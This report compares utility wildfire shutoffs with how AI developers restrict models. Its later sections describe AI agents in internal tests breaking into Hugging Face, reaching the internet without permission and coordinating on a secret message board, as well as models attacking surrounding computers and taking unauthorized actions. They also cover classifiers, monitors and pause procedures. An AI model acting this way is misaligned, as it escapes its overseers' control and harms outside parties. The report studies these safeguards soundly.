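PG&E tried fast-trip settings on about half of its lines in high-risk areas in 2021 and used them on all lines in those areas from 2022. That left no similar lines without the settings for comparison, so Warner and colleagues compared dangerous days before and after the change. They trained a computer model on fires from 2015 to 2019 to estimate how likely each circuit was to start a fire on a given day. They used a second model to identify the days before the change when PG&E would have turned the settings on.

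The estimates cover only fires that start when vegetation touches a local distribution line, because these account for 98 percent of the land burned by fires from PG&E's distribution lines. On a high-risk day, the settings reduced the chance of such a fire by 82 percent, with an uncertainty range of 67 to 90 percent. Clearing all vegetation within 12 feet of the lines reduced it by 48 percent, but that estimate is much less certain, with a range of 3 to 73 percent.

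A before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of the settings because PG&E made other improvements at the same time. The researchers adjusted for several of these, including tree clearing, buried lines and shutoffs. The margins of error also don't account for any mistakes in the model that estimated the danger. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain all of an effect this large.

Fast-trip settings may work even better with other equipment. *Quantifying the Economic Value of Active Grid Response in High Fire-Risk Areas* uses PG&E's data from 2022 to 2025 to evaluate a sensor called Gridscope. While the settings were on, lines with the sensors had 48 percent fewer fires. Outages were typically 16 percent shorter.

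Warner and colleagues assumed that vegetation cannot start a fire by touching a line that has no power. They did not measure the effect of shutoffs. The assumption is reasonable for most lines, although the idle tower in Eaton Canyon shows that a line can arc without a power supply of its own.

### Cost per building saved

Warner and colleagues also estimated the cost of each precaution per building saved from fire, including customers' losses from outages. Fast-trip settings were the cheapest. Combining them with shutoffs on the worst days cost more, but still less than burying lines. Extra tree clearing cost the most because the vegetation grows back.

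Cheap precautions such as fast-trip settings and shutoffs also weaken the case for burying power lines, because they leave fewer fires for buried lines to prevent. Once a utility uses them, each building saved by burying lines costs about four times as much. The researchers estimate that PG&E could match the safety of its plan to bury 10,000 miles of line while burying little or none, and save about $30 billion.

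This is good evidence for fast-trip settings but weaker evidence for shutoffs. The researchers left the 2019 shutoffs out of the cost comparison because those were much larger than later ones, so their favorable result applies to the smaller shutoffs PG&E learned to carry out afterward. They also counted only buildings, not deaths or smoke, so they probably understate the benefit of every precaution.

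### What an hour without power costs

The same researchers had to decide what an hour without electricity is worth. They assumed a value for each lost kilowatt-hour, which differs by type of customer. Multiplying that by average use gives the following losses:

| Customer | Share of outage time | Loss per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 85% | $2.40 |
| Household with a registered medical need | 5% | $80 |
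| Small business | 9% | $47.50 |
| Larger business | 1% | $345 |

The average loss is about $14 an hour. Ordinary households spend by far the most time without power but bear only about 15 percent of the total loss. Nearly 30 percent falls on the few households with a medical need, based on an assumed value of $100 per kilowatt-hour for their electricity.

At $14 an hour per customer, cutting power to 700,000 customers for 48 hours would cost them about $460 million. The researchers also tested values a third higher and a third lower, which would give a range of about $310 million to $615 million. Malloy's estimates of the net cost of extra shutoffs varied far more, mainly because he considered a much wider range of values for electricity.

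A fixed hourly value is also too simple. The first hour without power may be only a nuisance to a family, but by the second day its food has spoiled and its batteries are dead. A warning reduces the loss because people can buy ice or stay with relatives, but PG&E failed to warn 50,000 customers in 2019.

Customers usually bear these losses themselves. According to the Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee's *Utility Wildfire Preparedness and Response* (2025), most insurance does not cover a shutoff because it is a "planned" event. Utilities open centers where people can charge devices and warm up or cool off, but the centers do not compensate them for lost wages or spoiled food.

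### Danger to health and safety

Power cuts do the most serious harm to people who need electricity to breathe or to keep medicine cold, and this harm is the hardest to price. A utility can give these people priority only if it knows about them, and not everyone who depends on a medical device registers.

A power cut also disrupts services that protect people. Homes with wells lose their water when the pump stops, and a town may have trouble refilling the tanks its firefighters rely on. If phone and internet service fail, people may not receive an evacuation order or be able to call an ambulance. Traffic signals go dark when people may need to leave. A generator helps with some of this, but running one indoors can poison a family with carbon monoxide.

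During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, one windstorm followed another, and some outages lasted longer than the backup supplies that communities had bought after earlier shutoffs. Cities in Ventura County received more than 700 emails from Edison, and officials struggled to find the important ones. The committee describes these problems in detail but does not estimate how many people they injured or killed. Without such figures, any comparison between shutoffs and fires is least reliable for deaths and injuries.

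The same people tend to lose power repeatedly, because a utility shuts off lines in the same dry, windy hills in each storm. Other people may benefit more from the shutoffs. A wind-driven fire can start on a rural line and destroy a suburb several miles away, and that suburb may keep its power during a shutoff.

Some customers would have lost power even without a shutoff. Los Angeles's city-owned utility refuses to cut power in advance because it believes the harm to health, safety and quality of life outweighs the benefit. Yet by the afternoon of January 8, about 155,000 of its customers, roughly a tenth, had no electricity because wind and fire had damaged equipment or crews had cut the power to help firefighters. A fair estimate of a shutoff's cost should leave out the outages that the storm would have caused anyway.

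### Are shutoffs worth it?

The Manhattan Institute's *Playing with Fire* argues that shutoffs usually cost society more than they save, unless they affect few customers. Its calculation starts with the 45 large fires that electrical equipment caused in California from 2009 to 2018. Each destroyed about 700 buildings and killed three people on average. Before adjusting for weather, the report estimates that 1,000 miles of line has about a 1 in 400 chance of starting such a fire over three days.

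Suppose each building is worth $1 million and each life $10 million. An average fire then does $730 million of damage, so a 1-in-400 chance of one carries an expected loss of about $1.8 million. If those lines serve 10,000 customers, three days without power would cost them about $10 million at $14 per customer per hour. The shutoff would be worthwhile only if the danger were more than about five and a half times the average.

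The danger could easily be that high in a dry windstorm, which both breaks power lines and spreads the flames. But if the utility cut off 100,000 customers to protect the same lines, the danger would have to be about 55 times the average to justify the shutoff. A small shutoff on the right lines may therefore be well worth it, while one that covers much of a region is much harder to justify.

The report also objects that utilities behave as though any fire could become another Camp Fire, when most are small. Disasters on that scale are rare, but they cause most of the damage, so they should count heavily in the decision. They also make estimates of average damage unreliable, because ten years of records might include one Camp Fire, two or none.

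### The lawsuit over the 2019 shutoffs

Anthony Gantner, a PG&E customer, sued the company in 2019 on behalf of Californians who had lost power that fall. He said they had gone "many days" without power, and he asked for $2.5 billion for losses such as spoiled food, lack of running water and missed business. Gantner argued that PG&E had neglected its lines for decades and that this neglect had made the shutoffs necessary. He did not argue that the company had broken the commission's rules.

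California law lets people sue a utility that breaks the law, but it also bars lawsuits that would interfere with the commission's work. A federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court whether that bar applied to Gantner. All seven justices agreed that it did. Justice Liu (2023), in *Gantner v. PG&E Corp*, gave three main reasons:

- The commission wants a utility to weigh the danger of a fire against the danger of an outage. If PG&E could owe billions for cutting the power, it might start weighing its legal bills too.
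- The commission reviews each shutoff by looking at conditions when the utility made the decision. A jury would be conducting a second review, covering decades of maintenance.
- A large award might push PG&E to improve its lines faster than the commission had planned for when it set electricity rates.

The first reason is the strongest, because fear of a lawsuit should not lead an executive to leave a dangerous line on during a storm. The third is harder to accept, since faster maintenance was what Gantner thought customers deserved. But customers would pay for much of that work, so the commission decides how much of it to approve.

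Liu admitted that the lawsuit might have encouraged PG&E to provide safer and more reliable service. He also accepted that some customers might never receive compensation, because the commission can penalize a utility but cannot award damages. He said they should take that complaint to the legislature.

The ruling does not protect utilities from every lawsuit over a shutoff. The court left open what would happen if a utility broke the commission's rules, so a customer who received no warning might have a better case than Gantner. The court also did not decide whether PG&E's terms of service protect the company. PG&E says the terms rule out liability whenever, in its "sole opinion", public safety requires a shutoff.

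### A $106 million penalty

PG&E did pay something for the 2019 shutoffs. In 2021 the commission penalized it $106 million, mostly for failing to warn customers. But Governor Newsom had already pressed the company to give each affected household a $100 credit and each small business $250. The commission subtracted $86 million for those credits, which left $20 million:

| Use of the remaining money | Amount |
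|---|---|
| Bill credits for customers in the affected areas | $12.2 million |
| Bill credits for customers with a registered medical need | $6.4 million |
| A program that provides backup batteries | $1.4 million |

PG&E's shareholders paid the entire $106 million penalty. That was about 4 percent of what Gantner had asked for, and less than a quarter of the $460 million estimate for a 48-hour shutoff of 700,000 customers. The commission imposed the penalty for poor notice and faulty websites, not for the outages themselves. If PG&E had warned everyone and kept its website running, it could have cut off just as many people without owing this penalty.

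In a separate decision, the commission found that PG&E had not identified the dangers of cutting the power or weighed them against the danger of a fire. This was arguably the more serious failure, because PG&E could not have known whether the shutoffs would do more good than harm. Yet the commission was "reluctant to impose monetary penalties", as Liu notes, because it recognized that utilities had needed shutoffs that year. It adjusted electricity rates instead.

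Penalties for later shutoffs were smaller. In 2022 the commission's staff proposed fining PG&E $12 million for the 2020 shutoffs, and PG&E's settlement over the 2021 shutoffs was smaller still. These shutoffs affected fewer people than the earlier ones, so the smaller penalties do not show that the commission had become more lenient.

### Why a utility may prefer to cut the power

A California utility can owe billions for a fire, but it seldom owes its customers anything for an outage. An invented example shows how this might affect its decisions. In each of three storms a year, a neglected line has a 1-in-100 chance of starting a fire that does $1 billion in damage, so the expected damage is $30 million a year. Cutting the power would cost customers $30 million per storm. Repairs that remove the danger would cost $20 million a year.

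| Choice | Yearly cost to everyone | Yearly cost to the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the line on | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cut the power in each storm | $90 million | $0 |
| Repair the line | $20 million | $20 million |

Repairing the line is best for society and cutting the power is worst, but the utility saves the most by cutting the power. If it also had to pay for outages, it would repair the line. The Manhattan Institute calls shutoffs "low-cost insurance" for the utility because the utility gives up only some electricity sales.

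The choice is less simple for real utilities. Customers pay for most repairs, and utilities profit from construction, which often gives them good reason to replace a line but not to trim more trees. The Wildfire Fund also caps what shareholders repay, which makes a shutoff less valuable to them. And a utility that cuts the power too often angers customers and politicians, as PG&E did in 2019.

### Have utilities come to rely on shutoffs?

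The commission and the utilities originally presented shutoffs as a temporary measure while the utilities strengthened their lines. The number of shutoffs fell each year after 2019, until it rose sharply in 2024. The earlier decline suggests that utilities were not using shutoffs as a free substitute for maintenance, since shutoffs should then have remained common.

The decline shows that shutoffs depend on more than unequal liability. Utilities installed switches that let them cut off fewer people, and regulators pressed them to do so. The weather also varies from year to year, which the Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee warns makes the annual totals hard to compare. A utility can look more careful in a mild fall than in a windy one even if its practices haven't changed.

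Outages caused by fast-trip settings do not count as shutoffs, which further complicates the comparison. In 2022 and 2023, PG&E's settings caused six to seven million customer-hours of outages a year, about half as many as Warner and colleagues assume for a typical year of shutoffs. Some of the apparent improvement in reliability may therefore have come from replacing shutoffs with fast-trip outages. The change was probably good for fire safety, but customers lost the advance notice that a shutoff allows.

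The prediction that utilities would spend too little on maintenance has also been only partly right. PG&E neglected its lines before 2019, as Gantner alleged, but all three large utilities have since spent heavily on fire prevention. The more serious problem now may be how they spend the money. The Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee's *Energy Affordability* (2025) recommends that the state prioritize the measures that prevent the most fires per dollar. On Warner and colleagues' figures, that would favor fast-trip settings over burying thousands of miles of line.

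The city-owned utility in Los Angeles is also liable for fires it causes even when it is not at fault, yet it does not use shutoffs. This suggests that liability alone is not enough to make a utility cut the power. The people who would lose electricity also elect the city's leaders, which may give the utility a stronger reason to keep the power on. But much of its territory is urban, so it may also have fewer lines that would justify a shutoff.

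The standard of acceptable fire risk suggested in the California Earthquake Authority's 2026 study could let private utilities rely less on shutoffs. A utility could leave the power on when fire danger is moderate with less fear of financial ruin. But it would still pay nothing for an unnecessary outage, and people who lost their homes in a fire might receive less compensation.

The legislature could also require utilities to credit customers for every hour of a shutoff, much like the payments Newsom demanded in 2019. That would compensate customers and make it more expensive to neglect a line. But it would also revive the danger Liu described, because a utility might hesitate to cut the power in a storm. A safer rule would charge shareholders for overdue repairs and inspections whether or not the utility cuts the power. The utility would then have a reason to fix the line before a storm,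 and it couldn't avoid the charge by leaving the power on in high wind.

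## How AI developers restrict a model's capabilities, and on what evidence

Unlike a utility, an AI developer can see what its customers ask for, so it can block a question about viruses and still answer one about taxes. It can also stop its own research, which can cause harm even when no customer is involved. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

### From one account to a whole model

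The restrictions below run from narrow to broad. The times are rough, and apply only to models that the developer still runs or controls.

| Restriction | How fast it works | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | Minutes after someone confirms misuse | The developer restores the account |
| Stricter filter on one subject | Hours to change a setting, weeks to train a new filter | The developer loosens or replaces the filter |
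| Sending risky requests to a weaker model | Seconds, for each request | The user changes the request or the subject |
| Removing tools or agent functions | Minutes to hours | The developer checks each use and turns it back on |
| Verified users only | At once for those shut out, but days or weeks to approve others | More users qualify, or the developer opens access to all |
| Delayed release | At once | The developer releases the model |
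| Full withdrawal | Hours | The developer restores access |

Suspending an account affects only that user, but a determined user can open another one. Developers look for misuse with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time. Anthropic uses them to decide when to act against a user, and can also respond more mildly by changing how its model interprets a prompt.

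A classifier can also block a whole subject for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how this works for Claude Fable 5, a very capable model that the company released publicly in June 2026. Harmless and harmful requests often look alike, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless. With a wider safety margin, the classifier misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more harmless ones, much as a lower wind threshold for shutting off power prevents more fires but causes more outages.

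Anthropic at first set such a wide safety margin for biology that Fable 5 refused almost every question on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In August the company introduced a more precise filter, which blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests in the company's tests. Fable 5 still refuses questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which both medical researchers and makers of biological weapons may ask.

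When Fable 5 refuses a request, an older or weaker Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and can switch back, but the same request may be blocked again. The filter checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger the switch even if the user's question was harmless.

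Users may not notice a restriction unless the developer tells them. Anthropic at first hid some of the protections meant to stop others from training models on Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation. Researchers accused the company of misleading them, and it apologized and made the protections visible two days after the release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

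Removing tools limits what a model can do rather than what it can discuss. An agent without internet access may still write a computer virus, but it cannot send one. OpenAI lets users of its coding agent choose, for each project, which websites the agent may visit. A developer can impose the same kind of limit on all users.

Developers often combine verified access with delayed release. In February 2026, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users write software with GPT-5.3-Codex but limited its riskier hacking abilities to vetted security professionals. The company also held back full access through its API, which lets other software use a model automatically and on a large scale (Fortune, 2026).

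Developers rarely withdraw a model entirely. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for vetted organizations that has fewer safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company withdrew both models that day. It cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality, much as a utility cuts power to a wider area when it lacks the switches to isolate one dangerous line. Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days, and customers could use Anthropic's other models in the meantime.

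### What takes the place of a wind forecast

Utilities can use wind forecasts to predict when and where a fire is most likely, and the danger falls when the wind dies down. AI developers have no indicator as good, so they have to combine several kinds of evidence, each covering only part of the danger.

**Capability tests** show what a model could do if someone misused it or it misbehaved. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

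Astra then scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026.

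This is strong evidence of ability, but it does not show who will try to misuse the model or whether the safeguards will stop them. It is like knowing how dry a hillside is without knowing when the wind will blow. Because the ability does not go away by itself, a restriction that starts with a capability test can end safely only if the safeguards improve, the likely targets fix their systems, or the test turns out to be wrong.

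A developer may restrict a model even if it scores low on risk tests. OpenAI at first limited a new model to about 20 customers, although it said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. It was concerned about unforeseen dangers, especially if people combined the model with other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

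**Reports of active misuse** are the most direct evidence that someone intends harm, but they come late. They resemble the calls about arcing wires that Altadena's firefighters answered before the Eaton Fire. A developer also sees only the misuse its monitoring catches, and a clever attacker can split a crime into requests that each look innocent.

Evidence of a jailbreak, in which someone bypasses a model's safeguards, is harder to interpret. The government's order in June followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in playing down the report, but if its tests were right, blocking Fable 5 would have done little to stop an attacker.

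Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. These scores would be a better guide to harm than the mere existence of a jailbreak. Every model probably has jailbreaks, so a developer that withdrew a model over each one could keep few, if any, on the market.

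An unpatched software flaw most resembles a damaged tree that a utility's crews have not yet removed, because the danger is specific and ends when people install a fix. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System is the closest thing in computer security to a fire-danger forecast. Each day it estimates the chance that attackers will use each publicly known flaw in the next 30 days, and for most flaws that chance is small. It cannot cover a flaw that a model has found and only its developer knows about.

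**Unexpected behavior** was the earliest warning before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store on May 12, and that another agent reached the internet without permission two weeks later. An OpenAI team noticed this kind of behavior in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

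OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This claim has the same weakness as PG&E's claim that its shutoff rules would have prevented the Camp Fire. OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the break-in, so we would expect the system to catch it.

Developers also have to consider false alarms. Most of OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control during testing seem to have done much less damage than the break-in. Even if only one in 80 led to such an attack, it would be worth stopping a test for an hour to investigate each one. But withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people use requires much better evidence.

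A lack of strange behavior is even weaker evidence. Anthropic investigated several incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests, and concluded that its pre-release audits had not revealed how serious the problem was.

The break-in did suggest one way to predict similar incidents. The test that the agents were taking had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their secret message board. An apparently impossible task, plenty of computing time and weak safeguards may together raise the risk of such an incident, much as dry grass and wind raise the risk of a wildfire. A developer can recognize those conditions before a test starts and monitor the test more closely. Anthropic has since added a test in which a model faces a hacking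 task that it cannot solve within the rules.

### Limits without an end date

Most of the restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced are standing limits. They are more like the rules on who may buy explosives than like a power shutoff, which responds to a temporary danger.

In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its safety policy required these protections for any model that reached a set level of ability, or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below that level. Anthropic had started preparing the protections before it had a model that needed them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

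The protections were narrow. Anthropic wanted to block long, detailed help with such weapons, but not every simple fact, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights. It set no end date, but said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was less dangerous than it had feared. That is a clear condition for lifting them, although Anthropic would do the testing itself. A year later, it restricted biology much more heavily with Fable 5.

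Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Instead, it gave access to selected organizations, with priority for companies whose software is critical to the internet and for maintainers of widely used free software. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says the limited release was meant to give defenders time to strengthen their code. Anthropic later extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

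Anthropic set no date for ending the restriction, which was meant to give defenders a head start. Defenders will eventually fix the flaws they find, but each new model may find flaws that the last one missed, so the need for a head start may not be temporary. The company released Fable 5 in June, before defenders had finished their work. An Anthropic executive told Fortune (2026) that it did so because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

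Anthropic still restricts the full model, offering the current version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only to vetted organizations. By default, the company keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. The public version, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model with safeguards that limit what it does in risky areas. In effect, Anthropic replaced a restriction on a whole model with one on its most dangerous abilities, much as a utility installs switches so that it can cut power to fewer people.

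OpenAI began verifying users for cybersecurity work in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It reasoned that a person who asks a model to find flaws in code may want to fix them or exploit them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) proposed checking users' identities and relaxing some safeguards for those the company trusted. Trusted users still could not use the model to steal data, spread malicious software or test other people's systems without permission.

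The program soon had several levels of access. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI let ordinary users check and repair their own code, while verified defenders could also analyze malicious software. Only customers who passed stricter checks could use a special version for authorized attacks on systems they were testing. The current program, Daybreak, covers the GPT-6.2 models released in November. Even approved customers must turn on the extra access for the work that needs it.

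OpenAI can lift this restriction for individual customers who pass its checks. It has not said what would make the checks unnecessary for everyone, and it is hard to see what would as long as attackers want the same help as defenders.

### Pauses after the July break-in

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in looked much more like a power shutoff. After a security alert on July 19 led the company to the agents' activity, it began stopping the tests still running. It then paused all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Engineers reviewed these runs one by one before letting any resume, as utility crews inspect a line before turning it back on.

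The company also took several longer steps:

- It deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and barred its own researchers from using it, as OpenAI (2026) reported. It has announced no plan to bring the model back.
- It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
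- It held back its largest planned training run until August 28, when new safety and security requirements were in place.

OpenAI restricted Astra for a reason unrelated to the break-in, in which that model had no part. After the test results in early August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and delayed the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

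By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of the test that had led to the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to attack the surrounding computers 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had not said in August what scores Astra would need, whereas PG&E at least publishes the score that indicates a shutoff. Without a passing score set in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have kept waiting if the results had been worse.

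Anthropic made similar pauses but disclosed them later. After three incidents of its own, it stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal tests too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by September, though some of the riskiest was still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the setup of the test environment.

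In mid-August, Anthropic said publicly that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be consistent with pausing only some of its training. But the public did not learn of those pauses until September 1, whereas a California utility must report each power shutoff within ten working days.

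OpenAI's biggest mistake may have been an earlier decision to resume its cybersecurity tests before finding out what had gone wrong. The agents' activity had knocked out the shared software store on July 4. OpenAI's security team closed one of the weaknesses, rebuilt the store and let the tests resume. By July 8, the agents had regained internet access and built a new message board. Hawaiian Electric had made a similar mistake in Lahaina when it restored current to broken lines without first finding out what was wrong.

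### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. After consulting the US government about what to disclose, they decided to restrict access to the findings and not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards so that their models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

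Only those added safeguards shut off a capability. Keeping the findings secret withholds information the companies already have, regardless of what their models can do. Both companies are still looking for weaknesses because, they argue, defenders need to find them before attackers do.

The companies gave no end date and no test for lifting the restrictions. The obvious test would be whether the world has moved to newer cryptography, based on different mathematics, that does not have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, but hospitals, banks and governments with old equipment may take much longer. The danger should therefore pass, as a windstorm does, but over years instead of days. Meanwhile, someone may use a rival's model to find the same weaknesses, and restrictions at these two companies cannot prevent that.

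Anthropic had made the opposite choice a few months earlier, in July, when it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used form of encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither attack affected any system then in use. The two decisions suggest a sensible rule, which is to publish a weakness if nobody depends on the broken system and otherwise to wait until people can replace it.

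### Who decides inside the company

In their safety frameworks, frontier developers specify which capabilities call for stronger protections and who decides whether a model has those capabilities. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation to the company's leaders, who made the decision. A board committee could overrule them. Google DeepMind assigned such decisions to internal councils.

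In each case, the decision belonged to people whose company would earn money from releasing the model. PG&E's Officer-in-Charge also works for the company, but PG&E loses little revenue from a shutoff, while a developer that delays a model may lose its lead over competitors. The frameworks are meant to correct for this by making caution the default. Anthropic added its protections to Opus 4 and OpenAI slowed Astra because they could not rule out a danger, though neither had proved one.

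These procedures can work quickly. OpenAI announced its first conclusion about Astra the day after reaching it. But a committee that reviews test results is too slow to stop an agent already attacking another company.

OpenAI now has a faster procedure for such emergencies. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems for investigation. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is severe, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. Up to an hour may therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, but a quicker attack could finish before the pause.

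The warning signs of late May did not reach the leaders who handled the outage on July 5. They did not know about the message board or understand how serious it was. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when employees must report a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it.

The company wants its systems to eventually shut down automatically after the most severe alerts. Fast-trip settings work the same way, and utilities already accept some needless outages from them. OpenAI has built an automatic monitor into the public version of Astra. If the monitor flags an agent's activity as possibly unauthorized, it pauses the task in ChatGPT and may prompt the user to review it. In the API, it stops the task.

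## What it costs to restrict AI capabilities

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave researchers a rare chance to measure what people lose when a developer shuts off its best model. Customers had the model for three days, lost it for 19, and then got it back, for reasons unrelated to their work.

### Losing the best model

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days. They worked on GitHub, where a proposed change to a project's code takes effect only when someone accepts it. Hua measured the share of changes accepted within a week. The comparison group was 8,908 programmers who used Anthropic's next-best model, Opus 4.8, and never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 4.3.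 The Fable 5 users proposed about as many changes a day during the suspension (5.0) as before the model came out (4.8) or after it returned (5.2).

Most of them had switched to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about 11 points higher on a standard coding test, but Hua suspects that people mostly use AI for work that either model can do. Many were also slow to switch back. In the first three days, 82 percent of their labeled changes named Fable 5, compared with 27 percent in the two weeks after its return.

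The measure is crude. About 93 percent of these programmers' changes were already being accepted before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement, and in a sample that Hua checked, the programmers had nearly always accepted their own work. A better model could have saved them hours without affecting the figures. Three days is also too short for anyone to come to depend on a model. The study is good evidence that ordinary programmers lose little when the second-best model stays available, but much weaker evidence about the hardest problems or about losing every model at once.

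Outages come closer to showing what people lose when an AI capability is shut off. When Anthropic's chat and coding tools failed on February 24, 2026, a startup founder claimed that Silicon Valley's productivity fell by 90 percent, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*, but that figure was not a measurement. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received 314,996 reports about Claude in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, but a count of complaints doesn't measure how much work people lost. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) reports a diary study of knowledge workers who went without language models for four days. Diaries and interviews can reveal where people depend on a tool, but not how much an hour without it costs.

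### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Before 2026, the main evidence came from Italy, whose data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that Italian programmers at organizations were 50 percent less likely to publish a software release in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely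 to produce any output in the first two days of the ban, perhaps because they no longer spent time correcting ChatGPT's mistakes.

*Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban, with France and Portugal for comparison, and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised open-source programmers' productivity by 6.4 percent, a more favorable result than the other study's. It also covered the weeks after the ban ended, so the two studies may disagree partly because four days is too short to show the effect of losing a tool.

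Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied Italian share prices and the analysts who follow them. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, companies with more exposure to generative AI fell about 8.7 percent behind similar European companies during the ban. This drop is too large to reflect only the cost of lost work. Shares often sell for 10 to 20 times a company's yearly profit, so the drop would be worth roughly a year's profit, though the ban lasted only about a month. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules. The analysts' output shows the effect on work more directly. Analysts in Italy cut the frequency of their forecasts by 29 percent relative to foreign analysts covering the same companies.

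All of these studies concern a 2023 chatbot that people could replace. GitHub's coding assistant and two rival chatbots still worked in Italy, and some people apparently got around the ban with software that hid their location. The studies' results therefore do not apply to a restriction on one subject, which would leave most users unaffected but might shut out a few specialists completely.

### Harmless requests that filters block

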